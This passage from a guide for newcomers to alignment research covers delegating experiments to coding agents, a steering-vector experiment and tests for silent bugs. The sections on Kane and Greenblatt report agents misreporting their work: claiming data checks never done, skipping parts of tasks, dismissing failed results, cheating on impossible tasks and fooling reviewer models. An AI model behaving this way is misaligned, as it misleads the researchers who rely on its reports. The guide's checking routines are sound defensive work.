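Someone therefore has to examine the code, or at least know what to ask about it, and the AI group in the trial did worst at debugging. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested debugging more directly. They had 35 students, academics and developers write one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat assistant, without telling them what would come next. They then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen.

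| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 33 seconds |
| Produced with the assistant | 80.0% | 42 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87 seconds |

The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming, and searching the assisted code for errors took only half a minute longer. But people missed about a fifth of the errors in the assisted code, compared with about a ninth in their own, and a missed error in an experiment can waste much more than ten minutes. They did not obviously test the assisted code more thoroughly to make up for this. One participant described their checking as "tests pass, zap, done". Nobody in this study used an agent, but an agent's code is probably closer to the unseen code, since the user may never have read it.

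A newcomer doesn't have to write every experiment by hand to become good at this. Oertel and colleagues found that writing the code by hand reduced the time per error by 22%, while each extra point on a five-point rating of general programming ability was associated with a 37% reduction. Participants rated their own ability, and those ratings may partly reflect other factors. But Balepur and colleagues also found that students who already knew more about web programming understood their agent's code better. Knowing how to program seems to help people check code they didn't write, so it makes sense to learn the basics by hand and delegate more afterwards.

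Nobody seems to have tested whether newcomers who learned PyTorch by hand catch more errors in agent-written experiments than newcomers who did not, which would settle the matter for alignment. The existing tests also took away tools that people normally have. Someone checking an experiment can run the code, print intermediate values and ask another model to look for mistakes. If models become dependable reviewers of experiment code, the comparison with compilers will be much more accurate than it is now.

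### A choice for each part of the barrier

A sensible rule is for newcomers to delegate work whose failures are obvious or easy to check, and to learn work whose failures they would have to recognise themselves. The table applies this rule to the five parts of the barrier, using the deception experiment as the example. The choices are judgments based on the indirect evidence above.

| Part | Choice | In the deception experiment |
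|---|---|---|
| Language and library syntax | Learn the core by hand, then delegate | Write one short script that sends the descriptions to the model and saves the answers. Leave later versions and charts to an agent. |
| Hardware and infrastructure | Delegate | Have an agent install the software. Know what the machine costs per hour, where it saves the results and how to shut it down. |
| Debugging | Learn by hand, then delegate crashes | For the first dozen or so errors, write down a likely cause before asking for a fix. |
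| Experimental design | Learn with an assistant as tutor | Define a misstated fault in writing, then ask a model for answers that the definition would put in the wrong category. |
| Interpretation of results | Learn by hand, with an assistant as critic | Read a sample of answers and write a conclusion before asking a model for other explanations. |

Syntax needs the most care, because it is the easiest part to delegate and newcomers need it to read everything else. Someone who has never worked with tensors can't tell whether a line averages over the 200 answers or over the words within each answer, and both versions may run without an error.

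Infrastructure is the safest part to delegate to an AI assistant because a failed installation stops the work instead of producing a misleading result. The main exceptions are leaving a rented machine running after the experiment ends, which adds to the bill, and deleting it before saving the results. A newcomer can learn to avoid both mistakes in an afternoon.

Debugging by hand is the part people are most likely to skip, because it is slow. A newcomer needn't do it for long. Once she can usually guess the cause of a crash correctly, she gains little from fixing the next one herself, though this doesn't hold for silent bugs.

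What to learn also depends on what someone already knows. A web developer already knows how to debug and can spend the time on tensors and statistics. A physicist may need little help with uncertainty or controls, but a lot with reading other people's code. A philosopher may be good at defining deception but still need several weeks of ordinary Python before any of this is useful.

### What to be able to code unaided

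Nanda's advice to newcomers in mechanistic interpretability shows how much to learn by hand. He tells them to spend at most a month on the basics and to learn the rest through small research projects. In that month they should become fluent with vectors and matrices, write a simple transformer from scratch, and learn one of the field's software libraries. They should also understand four techniques well enough to code them on a small model such as GPT-2 Small:

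- Activation patching copies some of the model's internal values from its run on one text into its run on another. If the output changes, those values mattered for the difference.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from the internal values.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits the internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Nanda asks newcomers to write code that uses one, not code that trains one.
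- Maximum activating examples are the texts that most strongly activate a given part of the model, and they offer a first guess at what that part responds to.

He treats other techniques as useful extras, including steering vectors, which push a model's behaviour in a chosen direction. But steering vectors make a good first exercise. The newcomer has a model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs a small model on both sets, and subtracts the average internal values for the sad prompts from those for the happy ones. She then adds the difference to the small model's internal values as it writes, and has another model rate how happy the results sound. If the ratings don't go up, she has a bug to find.

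Nanda's list is for interpretability, so someone who studies only model behavior needs a different one. For the deception experiment, a reasonable minimum would be knowing how to query a model from a script, write instructions for a grading model, compare its grades with her own, and calculate a rate with its margin of error.

Nobody has tested Nanda's list against a shorter one. When he wrote it in September 2025, he thought coding agents were bad for learning and preferred an editor that made the model's code easier to read. Agents have improved a lot since then, so his choice of tools may be out of date. His reason still applies, because people have even less cause to read the code that a better agent writes.

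### Using an assistant as a tutor

For ARENA's coding exercises, Nanda tells newcomers to use only a chat model in the browser, treat it as a tutor, and never paste its code into their answers. With any new library, he says they should first try to write the code themselves and ask for help when they get stuck. The seven people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who asked only about concepts worked in a similar way.

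Outside exercises, he wants people to use models heavily but do some of the thinking themselves. After reading a paper, they should explain it to the model in their own words and ask what they got wrong. They can also ask for new exercises in ARENA's style, with blank functions to fill in and tests that check the answers. He recommends giving the model the paper or the library's source code first, so it doesn't have to rely on memory.

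Models tend to give overly positive feedback on a user's work, so Nanda suggests pretending that someone else wrote it. A newcomer who has written an explanation of activation patching might give the model a survey of the field and tell it that a friend wrote the explanation and would be offended by anything less than blunt criticism. She then corrects the explanation and repeats this until the feedback contains no important corrections.

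A model told to be harsh may also invent faults, and a newcomer will struggle to notice. Nanda suggests asking two models the same question, having one criticize the other's answer, and giving more weight to points that both made independently. He also suggests asking for supporting quotations and checking that they are real. Two models can still make the same mistake, especially about a recent technique. When the disagreement is about code, it is better to run a small example with a known answer.

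A newcomer also needs more than her own impression to judge whether the tutoring is working. More than half of the people Oertel and colleagues asked gave the same rating to their understanding of the code they had written themselves and the code they had produced with the assistant, although on average people found fewer errors in the assisted code. A simple check is to wait two days, close the assistant, and rewrite the central function of an exercise in an empty file. She can then change one line, write down what she expects to happen, and run it. If she can't write the function or predicts the wrong result, she knows what to work on before she lets an agent write that kind of code for her.

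## Delegating a first experiment and checking the agent's account of it

The happiness steering vector from Nanda's guide is a good first experiment to delegate. It needs only a small model and a few hundred short texts, so a newcomer can read a fair share of the output herself. A coding agent can write all the code in minutes, but it can also turn a failed experiment into a convincing chart and a confident summary, and the newcomer has to be able to tell when it has.

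### What the experiment does

GPT-2 Small splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and processes them in 12 layers, with each layer working on the results of the one before it. After every layer, the model has 768 numbers for each token, called activations. A steering vector is a list of 768 numbers that the code adds to the activations.

To make one for happiness, the newcomer's code records the activations for the 32 happy and 32 sad prompts at a middle layer, say the sixth, and subtracts one average from the other:

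v = mean activation on happy prompts − mean activation on sad prompts

While GPT-2 Small writes new text, the code replaces each activation h at that layer with

h' = h + a × v

where a is the strength of the push. With two numbers in place of 768, suppose the happy average is (2.0, 0.5) and the sad average is (1.2, 0.9). Then v is (0.8, −0.4), and at strength 2 an activation of (1.0, 1.0) becomes (2.6, 0.2). A strength of 1 is just enough to move the average sad activation onto the average happy one.

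If v captures happiness, a second model's ratings of the mood should go up with a.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as ordinary English grammar. It leaves mood and anything else that differs between the two sets. If most of the happy prompts describe weddings, v will push the model towards weddings too.

### From the question to the full run

Before opening the agent, the newcomer writes down her question and the result she expects. She might ask whether v makes GPT-2 Small's writing happier than an equally large push in a random direction does. She might predict that the average mood rating, on a scale of 1 to 10, will be at least one point higher at strength 4 than with no push. Nanda recommends keeping track of which claims came before the results, because a prediction that comes true is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. He also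 suggests spending five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false. An agent can add to that list, but she should make the prediction herself. Choosing a good question is much harder, but Nanda has already done that for her.

Next she specifies the data, the layer, the strengths and the outcome. Suppose she picks 20 neutral openings, such as "The man walked into the shop and", and wants five continuations of each at each of the strengths 0, 2, 4 and 8, which makes 100 texts per strength. The second model will rate each text's mood and judge separately whether it makes sense, since a string of cheerful words could score well on mood alone. At this stage the agent is most useful for listing the choices her plan leaves open. For example, the mean activation could cover every token in a prompt or only the last one. If she doesn't decide, the agent may pick one without telling her.

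The agent then writes the code and runs a tiny version, with four prompts of each mood, two openings, two strengths and one continuation of each. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the parts work together, but it can't test the prediction. The margin of error on the difference between two averages is roughly

1.96 × √(s²/n + s²/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and n is the number of texts at each strength. If s is two points, the margin is about 0.55 points with 100 texts per strength and 1.75 points with ten. The tiny version has two.

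The newcomer reads everything from the tiny run, including the prompts, before she looks at the agent's summary. Nanda considers reading the data a fantastic use of time and warns that it is often poor quality. The newcomer might find "happy" prompts that are not happy, or continuations that stop after three words. The agent can help by building a viewer for the data. Boyd Kane, a MATS fellow in early 2026, says a small script that displayed his data in colour in the terminal got him to actually review it.

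Once the texts look right, she adds controls. Running the same code with a = 0 adds nothing, which gives the baseline. For the random control, the agent draws a vector of 768 random numbers and rescales it to the same norm as v, so that it pushes just as hard. With so many dimensions, its direction is almost at right angles to v, so it does not push towards happiness. She should use five random vectors, one for each continuation of an opening, in case one of them happens to affect mood.

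Nanda describes a case where this control mattered. One team developed a method for making models forget selected knowledge and believed it worked by finding a meaningful steering vector. Follow-up work found that a random vector worked just as well, because the vector the method added was so large that it broke the model.

She also rates about 30 texts herself, without knowing which strength or vector produced them, and compares her ratings with the second model's. The agent can shuffle the texts, but she has to judge for herself whether they sound happy.

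These invented results show how the controls help her read the outcome:

| Strength (a) | Mood with v | Mood with random vectors | Texts with v that make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | same texts | 92% |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 90% |
| 4 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 81% |
| 8 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 22% |

Her prediction holds at strength 4, where mood rises by 1.9 points with v and hardly changes with random vectors. Strength 8 has the highest mood rating, but most of those texts are nonsense, perhaps the word "happy" over and over. An agent told to find the best strength could easily report 8.

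The full run has 700 texts: 400 with v, including those at strength 0, and 300 with random vectors. GPT-2 Small runs on an ordinary laptop, and the ratings should cost a few dollars at most. The agent carries out the run, but the newcomer decides when to start and records any change to the plan made after she has seen results. If she wants to claim that steering is useful, and not only that it works, she also needs to compare it with changing the prompt. Nanda would ask whether steering does better than, for instance, putting a cheerful sentence before each opening.

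### Kane's twelve weeks at MATS

Kane worked with coding agents throughout his fellowship, from January to March. He had never used a GPU and had no formal research experience, but he could already program and had worked in a terminal for years. By the end he had run experiments on 32 rented GPUs at once. He and a teammate later submitted a paper to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

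This is good evidence that agents have lowered the machine learning barrier for people who can program. We can learn little from it about a philosopher who can't read Python, because Kane still had to review code and spot flaws in it. He also had a lot of help from mentors at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who went through his results with him every week. He sometimes learned at these meetings that he had spent a whole day on an experiment that could never have worked.

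Kane settled on running two agents at a time, each on a different experiment, and sometimes added a third or fourth for small jobs such as drawing graphs. When he tried four real experiments at once, all four had critical logical flaws. He couldn't keep all the experiments in his head well enough to supervise the agents.

A simple calculation suggests why the limit is so low. Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes, and its user then needs 30 minutes to read the results and decide what to do next. While she does this, a second agent can work, so two experiments fill all her time. The general limit is

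1 + (time the agent works alone ÷ time the person needs to check)

If a newcomer needs an hour to check half an hour of the agent's work, her limit is 1.5, so she can't keep up with two experiments at once. A faster agent lowers the limit further, because her checking still takes an hour. The true limit is probably lower than calculated, because the calculation leaves out the effort of switching between experiments, which seems to have been Kane's main problem.

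Kane is only one person, and most researchers at OpenAI run more agents than he did. But they have far more experience, and several of their agents may be working on the same experiment. A newcomer should probably start with one experiment and add a second only when she can explain the design and latest result of the first without looking them up.

Kane also found research needed much more computing than he had expected. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week, or $12,000 over the programme, and he and his teammate asked for another $3,000. A few fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning each used more than $40,000 of computing over three months. MATS has since doubled the weekly budget for its next group. Kane had assumed he could pay for his experiments from his salary, but he now thinks serious work mostly needs funding.

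Some of that money went toward working faster. Two GPUs for eight hours and 32 GPUs for half an hour both come to 16 GPU-hours, but Kane made much faster progress once he switched to the shorter runs on 32 GPUs. He avoided some waste by writing code on a cheap machine without a GPU, testing it on one GPU, and renting many only for the full run. These choices will start to matter when a newcomer moves on from GPT-2 Small to training larger models. As agents make code easier to write, the cost of computing may become the larger obstacle for people outside a funded programme.

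His main regret about method was not keeping a log of his mistakes. He repeated some errors when setting up experiments and had to rerun work that was otherwise sound. A newcomer could keep such a log in a file and have the agent read it at the start of each session.

### Misleading reports from code that runs

Kane used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first with the model Opus 4.6 and later with Opus 4.7. He found it very good at quickly writing code that works, but bad at scientific thinking. In the cases below, the agent's report would mislead even if its code had no errors.

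The agent sometimes reported checking data that it had not really read. Kane had it use another model to generate texts that showed a certain trait, then check their quality. The agent would report that the dataset was good, but when Kane read the texts himself, many showed the trait only weakly or discussed it instead of showing it. Sometimes the agent had only searched for words that tend to go with the trait. In the steering experiment, a word search like this would accept "Happiness is a common theme in poetry" as a happy prompt.

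The agent also described reviews as blind when they were not, although it could explain well how a blind review works. Kane wanted other agents to compare two datasets and guess which behaviour distinguished them. One set contained examples of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The agent often put the answer in the file name, as in "examples-of-sycophancy", where the reviewer could see it. The newcomer could have the same problem when she rates her 30 texts by hand. To avoid it, she needs all the texts in one shuffled file, labelled with meaningless numbers, and the key in another file that she doesn't open until she has finished.

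The agent also tended to do only part of a long, repetitive job. When Kane asked it to check, say, 150 responses, it would look at only some of them. He gave it access to another model so that a script could check every response, but the agent would often check fewer than 10% and stop. If 15 of the 150 responses are faulty and the agent reads 15 at random, it will miss every faulty one about 19% of the time. If it reads the first 15 in the file, the chance of missing them all could be much higher, because faults often occur together.

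Kane also saw the agent dismiss results that didn't fit. In his example, an evaluation scored 2 out of 4, and the agent attributed the two failures to noise and declared success. With four cases, a score of 2 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the result didn't support a conclusion either way. The agent's summaries could also mislead through emphasis. In them, the agent put a large green tick beside a dataset's row count of 500, but gave much less prominence to the fact that the rows contained no responses.

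### Greenblatt's argument and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks these failures are part of a general pattern. In April 2026 he argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models oversell work that is hard to check. He said they skip parts of a task, play down problems, and report that they have finished when they have not. He was writing mainly about Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but expected much of it to apply to other models.

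Greenblatt guesses that the cause is training, in which developers reward models for outputs that a grader scores highly. When a task is hard to check, the grader can't always tell good work from work that only looks good, which is often easier to produce. Training would therefore favour habits such as skipping a difficult step without mentioning it, and the model would keep those habits when people use it. He calls the result "apparent-success-seeking" and doesn't think it involves deliberate sabotage.

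Several of his examples resemble a newcomer's project. In one small research task, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The agent often skipped substantial parts without reporting it. In another case, he had agents write questions that took more than one step to answer, but the first version gave away an intermediate answer. The agent showed him a neat sample when he asked to see some of the data and mentioned no problem, but it identified the fault immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

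Greenblatt did not measure any of this systematically, and he says his use of agents is unusual because he often gives them very difficult tasks and leaves them to work unsupervised for a long time. He expects fewer problems when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary software. The steering experiment falls between these cases. The task is small and the newcomer watches it closely, but no automatic test can verify that a prompt is really happy. Kane, whose projects were closer to a newcomer's, said his experience was very similar to Greenblatt's. This gives Greenblatt's account some support, though both mostly used the same company's models.

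The longest reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* came from a commenter who said they were probably one of the AI company employees Greenblatt was arguing against. The commenter accepted that the overselling was real, and the post convinced them it was more common than they had thought, but they objected to the overall picture. A few years ago, many people expected models this capable to pursue harmful goals of their own or undermine their training and oversight, and the commenter saw no sign of this in current models. They attributed the overselling to simple learned habits, which would make it easier to detect and less dangerous than a deliberate strategy.

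Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He also thought it very unlikely that current models were scheming, but was less sure that researchers would notice if a future model began to. Another commenter, who broadly sided with the employee, thought developers were making progress in reducing overselling, but not as quickly as people were giving models high-stakes work.

Most of this disagreement is about what to call "misaligned" and what to expect from future models. It makes little difference to a newcomer, because both sides accept that an agent's account of hard-to-check work can be badly wrong. The employee also said that current models were not aligned enough to automate alignment research.

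Whether an agent tells the truth when asked directly matters more for checking. Greenblatt found that it usually did. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it would typically say at once that it hadn't. The employee agreed that models generally admit their mistakes when asked.

One commenter pointed to exceptions in examples that Anthropic had published of its model Mythos Preview. In one, a user asked why part of a job was taking so long. The model had never started that part, but it invented technical details and discouraged the user from checking. The employee replied that the examples came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one.

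Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, had a similar problem when he used Claude to write a paper. After several rounds of corrections, he asked Claude to look for more errors, and it found none. He then discovered that it had dropped one source of uncertainty from a plot because including it made the error band too wide, and had smoothed the curve to make it look better. Asking directly also can't reveal a mistake that the model hasn't noticed. Asking is still worthwhile because it takes seconds, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence that the work is correct.

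### Whether later models do better

In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be much smaller, or at least no longer among the main things limiting how useful agents are, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He was comparing tasks equally hard for the models of the time, so better results on today's tasks would not be enough to prove him right. He also thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on work where experts disagree about what is good.

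The evidence since then is mixed. Opus 4.6 left fewer of his tasks unfinished than Opus 4.5 but cheated more, possibly because he had started giving it harder work. Anthropic said that Opus 4.7, released shortly after his post, improved on many of these behaviours. One commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tried it and agreed, especially about the tendency to complete only part of a task. Kane doesn't separate his experience of Opus 4.7 from that of Opus 4.6.

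Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt, who had not used it, guessed that it was somewhat better but not hugely. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. OpenAI itself reports that Astra and Sol are worse than their predecessor at reporting known obstacles.

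These results come from different companies and tests, and none involved newcomers' experiments. A newcomer can get more relevant evidence by testing her own agent. She could add five sad prompts and five neutral ones to a copy of the happy set, ask the agent for a full audit, and count how many of the ten it reports. If it finds only six, she should not rely on its audits of the real prompts. Finding all ten would show only that it can catch obvious faults in a short list.

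### A checking routine

The newcomer can begin with questions that have definite answers:

- How many prompts, texts and ratings are there, and what is the path to each file?
- How many ratings failed, and what did the code do with them?
- Which texts did you read in full, and which did you only search or sample?
- Which of my instructions did you change or leave out?

She then opens the files and counts the ratings herself. The full run should have 700. If there are 683, she needs to find out what happened to the other 17. Perhaps the rating model returned no score for texts that made no sense, and the code dropped them. If most of those texts came from strength 8, the average there would leave them out, and the push would look less damaging than it was.

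Next she draws a random sample of the raw records herself and reads it. If a fault affects a share p of the records, a random sample of n will miss it with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 records, she has a 4% chance of missing a fault that affects a tenth of them, and a 21% chance if it affects a twentieth. She should take extra records from strengths 0 and 4, because her main result depends on them. The texts with the highest ratings are also worth reading, because she is most likely to find text there that is cheerful but makes no sense.

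After that she recalculates the headline number, which is the 1.9-point rise in mood in the invented results, by taking two averages from the ratings file in a spreadsheet. This catches a wrong chart or a figure the agent made up, but it can't show that the code added v correctly. To check that, she could write her own short script that applies v to a few openings and see whether the mood changes in the same way. If an agent wrote most of the code for a key experiment that someone plans to publish, Nanda recommends writing it again by hand.

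A second model can then review the work. Greenblatt finds that reviewers give a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases, but the Redwood Research post lists several ways in which they fail:

- When an agent starts its own reviewer, it sometimes gives instructions that lead to a much less critical review.
- A persuasive write-up can convince the reviewer that the agent achieved something it did not, occasionally even when the reviewer has instructions to look for that very kind of cheating.
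- Reviewers miss cheating much more often when nobody tells them to look for it.
- Their ratings of quality can have surprisingly little to do with real progress, partly because work that cheats and overstates its results looks better.

The newcomer can avoid some of this by starting the reviewer herself in a new session. She gives it her original instructions, the code and the raw files, but not the agent's summary. She also names the faults that worry her, such as missing ratings, file names that reveal the strength, and random vectors shorter than v. She should ask for the file and line behind every criticism and check those herself, because reviewers also invent problems. A commenter who runs a security company said that when a model finds nothing wrong with a customer's code, it tends to report harmless features as faults.

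More reviewing doesn't fully solve the problem. Where the problem was worst, Greenblatt combined special instructions with extra checks he designed for that fault. He estimates that this fixed about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another, and says it would have worked less well without his judgment.

For an experiment of this size, the routine should take an hour or two, most of it reading. Mentors and programme staff can do a shorter version. They can ask for the prediction the newcomer wrote before the run, choose ten record numbers themselves, and have her open those records and explain what each one shows.

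## Finding silent bugs in generated experiment code

An agent can describe its work truthfully and still have written code that measures the wrong thing. The row counts match, the averages agree with the chart, and the agent reports no problem because it hasn't noticed one. To find a silent bug like this, the newcomer has to test the code as well as check the agent's account of it.

### Why nothing crashes

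A Python program stops when it reaches an operation it can't carry out, such as opening a missing file or multiplying arrays with incompatible sizes. Many mistakes in an experiment don't cause such a failure. For example, code that reads the wrong token or layer of GPT-2 Small still gets 768 activations, and every later step runs without an error.

Language models also tolerate bad input. If the code garbles the format of a question, the model usually writes a slightly worse answer. Training hides mistakes too, because it fits the model to whatever data the code supplies. The logged training error can fall even when a third of the labels are wrong.

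Researchers often notice a bug only because a number looks odd. Someone who has trained many linear probes would distrust one that classifies statements as true or false from GPT-2 Small's activations with 99% accuracy. A newcomer doesn't know what accuracy to expect, so she will probably be pleased with the result. Her written prediction doesn't protect her much, since a bug can confirm a prediction as easily as refute it. She is also more likely to look for mistakes when a result disappoints her, so the bugs she misses will tend to be those that produce results supporting her hypothesis.

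### Errors in what the model receives and what the code reads

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Each family of models arranges these markers in its own format, called a chat template. Code that uses another model's template, or none, still gets answers. Nanda warns newcomers that the wrong format may lower performance only a little, so they may not notice that it is corrupting their results. He suggests searching hard for the documentation and comparing the model's scores with official ones.

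The mistake is sometimes visible in the model's answers. The model may continue the user's question instead of answering it, or write both sides of the conversation. In the deception experiment, it could be harder to see. Some templates have no separate place for the instructions that make the model a salesman, and the code might leave them out. The two versions would then be identical, and the newcomer would conclude that working on commission doesn't affect a model's honesty.

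Layer and position errors often come from indexing. Python indexes from zero, so the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small has index 5. But some libraries put the model's input at the start of their list of layer outputs, so the sixth layer's output has index 6. An agent that mixes the two conventions will take the happiness vector from one layer and add it at the next.

A probe for truth should use activations from the end of a statement, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and a token's activations can't depend on anything that comes after it. At the first token, the activations are the same for every statement that begins with "The". Code that uses the wrong token position usually produces accuracy close to chance, or a steering vector that barely works. A newcomer may mistake either one for a real negative result and drop a good idea.

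Padding causes a different error. Models process texts in batches, and the code pads the shorter texts with extra tokens until all have the same length. A mask marks which tokens to ignore. If the code pads a 10-token prompt to 40 tokens, then ignores the mask and averages the activations over all 40 positions, three quarters of the average comes from padding. If the sad prompts are longer than the happy ones, the happiness vector will partly measure length. One symptom is that a prompt's average changes when the newcomer runs it in a different batch.

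Training code needs a second mask, which should limit the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each token, to the tokens the model is meant to learn to write. Without this mask, the model also learns to write the user's questions. If the mask covers the wrong turn, the model may learn to write only the questions. The loss falls in every case, so a sign of this bug is that the loss improves while the model's answers hardly change.

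### Errors in scoring the answers

When something goes wrong, Python raises an exception, and a programmer can add a handler that tells the program what to do instead of stopping. Handlers are useful in a long run, because one failed request shouldn't end a job with 700 texts. But a handler is dangerous if it replaces a missing result with a value that looks like data. Suppose the rating model fails on a fifth of the texts at strength 4, and the handler records a 5 for each of them. If the other texts have an average mood of 7.0, the reported average is 6.6.

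After a crash, an agent can easily "fix" the code by adding an error handler that fills in a default rating whenever a call fails. The symptom is an unusual number of identical ratings. A better handler leaves the rating blank and saves the error message, so the run continues without a made-up result.

A parser can do the same damage without any exception. It is the piece of code that finds the verdict in the grading model's reply and turns it into a category. These two lines of Python then look like a reasonable way to calculate a deception rate:

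```
deceptive = sum(v == "deceptive" for v in verdicts)
rate = deceptive / len(verdicts)
```

The first line counts the verdicts that read exactly "deceptive", and the second divides that count by the number of responses. A response with no readable verdict adds to the total but not to the count, so the code treats it as honest. The code also treats a verdict of "Deceptive", with a capital letter, as honest.

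Suppose the newcomer wants to know whether a model deceives less when it reasons at length before answering. She collects 200 responses in condition A, where the model answers briefly, and 200 in condition B, where it reasons first. Some responses in B are so long that the grading model runs out of space before reaching a verdict.

| | A: brief answer | B: long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 200 | 200 |
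| Readable verdicts | 200 | 140 |
| Deceptive, among readable | 60 | 42 |
| Rate the code reports | 30% | 21% |
| Rate among readable verdicts | 30% | 30% |

In the code's output, reasoning appears to cut deception by nine percentage points, although the deception rate among readable verdicts is the same in both conditions. A standard significance test gives p ≈ 0.04, so the false effect would pass the usual threshold for publication.

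Dropping the 60 unreadable responses makes the effect disappear, but this is valid only if the failures are unrelated to deception. Deceptive responses might be longer because they contain more justification, and so cause more failures. If 36 of the 60 were deceptive, the true rate in B would be 78 out of 200, or 39%, and reasoning would be associated with more deception, not less. Without reading the 60 responses, she knows only that the rate in B is between 21%, if none of them are deceptive, and 51%, if all of them are. She can fix this by giving the grading model more space and running it again, or by grading the 60 by hand.

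### Results that are too good

Researchers test a probe on examples left out of training, because it could have memorised the training examples. Leakage happens when information about the test examples gets into training. The probe then scores well on the test and badly on new data.

The most obvious form of data leakage is the same example appearing in both the training and test sets. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes two others that are harder to see. In one, the code rescales the data using the mean and standard deviation of the whole dataset before setting some of it aside for testing, so the training data contains information about the test data. In the other, which Samsonau found in a published forecasting project, the code cuts a time series into overlapping windows before splitting them into training and test sets, so a test window can share most of its values with a training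 window.

An untuned baseline also produces a result that is too good, even if every number in it is correct. A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. Suppose the newcomer asks whether steering makes GPT-2 Small's output more cheerful than adding a cheerful sentence to the start of the prompt does. The agent tries steering at 12 layers and four strengths, then compares the best of these 48 versions with the first cheerful sentence it wrote. Steering may look better only because the agent tried more versions of it.

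Picking the best of many versions can make a method look better than it is by chance alone. If 20 versions are equally good and random variation moves each score by about two points, the highest-scoring one will on average score 3.7 points above its true level. The warning signs are a baseline that does worse than published work suggests and an advantage that shrinks on fresh data. The newcomer can give the method and the baseline the same number of attempts, choose the best version of each on one set of openings, and compare those two versions on another set.

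### Five tests

Each of these tests gives the newcomer an expectation that she would otherwise lack.

| Test | What should happen | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one small batch | The model memorises it | Broken training code, wrong loss mask | Leakage, wrong labels |
| Reproduce a published score | The scores agree within the margin of error | Wrong template, bad parser | Errors in code that only her experiment uses |
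| Run a case with a known answer | The code returns that answer | Wrong layer or position, padding, parsers, default values | Faults that the case doesn't trigger |
| Count rows at every stage | No unexplained change | Lost responses, parser failures, duplicates | Default values, which keep the count intact |
| Shuffle the labels by unique prompt and retrain | Accuracy falls to chance | Prompts that appear in both training and test data | Poor scoring, weak baselines |

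Eight examples are enough for the small batch. The loss should fall almost to zero, and the model should then reproduce the eight answers when given the questions. Checking the answers matters because, if the mask is wrong, the model can memorise the questions and still reach a low loss. The test won't catch wrong labels, since a model can memorise them as easily as right ones.

Reproducing a published score takes more questions than a newcomer might expect. If a model's true score is 70%, a test of 200 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way, so she could easily miss a wrong template that lowers the score by three points. She needs about 900 questions to bring the margin down to three points. She also has to copy the published set-up closely, including the prompt's wording and any worked examples, or the scores will differ even if her code is correct.

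Cases with a known answer are the most flexible, because she can build one for almost any part of the code. For the parser, she could write 25 grading replies: ten that say "deceptive" in various ways, ten that say "honest", and five that are cut off early. The code should report ten, ten and five. For the steering vector, she can record the activations with and without steering. The difference should be exactly a × v at the chosen layer and zero at every earlier layer. To test the padding, she can run one prompt alone and then in a batch with longer ones. Its average activations should stay the same apart from rounding.

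An agent can write these cases, but she should decide the expected answers. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes generated tests that pass even though the code they test is wrong. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as deceptive, its tests may well contain the same misunderstanding.

Counting is the easiest check, and it would have exposed the parser bug at once. Condition B has 200 prompts, 200 responses and 200 grading replies, but only 140 verdicts. She should count the distinct prompts as well as the rows, and list how often each value occurs so that an unusual number of 5s stands out.

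### Why to shuffle by prompt

Shuffling labels is the least intuitive of the tests, and a natural way of doing it fails. Shuffling is meant to break the connection between the examples and their labels, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels has nothing real to learn and should be right about half the time on test data. If it does much better, it must be getting the test labels from somewhere else.

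Suppose an agent gathers 1,000 true and false statements from several overlapping lists, but only 200 are distinct, each appearing five times. It trains a probe on a random 80% of the rows and tests it on the rest. Almost every test row has a copy in the training data, since the chance that all four other copies landed in the test set is only about 0.2%. The probe has 768 weights, enough to memorise 200 statements, so it can score highly without learning anything about truth.

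If the newcomer shuffles the labels row by row, the five copies of a statement get separate random labels. A copy in the training data might be labelled "true" while another in the test data is labelled "false". Memorising statements no longer helps, so accuracy drops to about 50% and the code appears to have no leak.

She should instead give each distinct statement one random label and copy it to all five rows. The labels are still meaningless, but the probe can memorise a statement's label in training and repeat it in the test. Accuracy stays far above 50%, which exposes the leak. To fix it, she should split the data by statement as well, so that all copies of a statement end up on the same side of the split. With the labels still shuffled, accuracy should then fall to about 50%.

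With only 40 statements in the repaired test set, one shuffle could give 60% by luck, so she should repeat it perhaps 20 times and average the results. Near-duplicates such as "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris" are different strings, so code that looks for identical text will give them separate labels. She has to group such pairs herself or check groups that an agent proposes.

### How common these bugs are in generated code

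Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 peer-reviewed studies of bugs in generated code, and have extended the review to cover work published up to June 2026. About 83% of the studies reported functional bugs, in which the code does the wrong thing. The functional bugs reported most often were errors of meaning or logic, many of which let a program run normally. Syntax errors, which stop the program, appeared in 48% of the studies.

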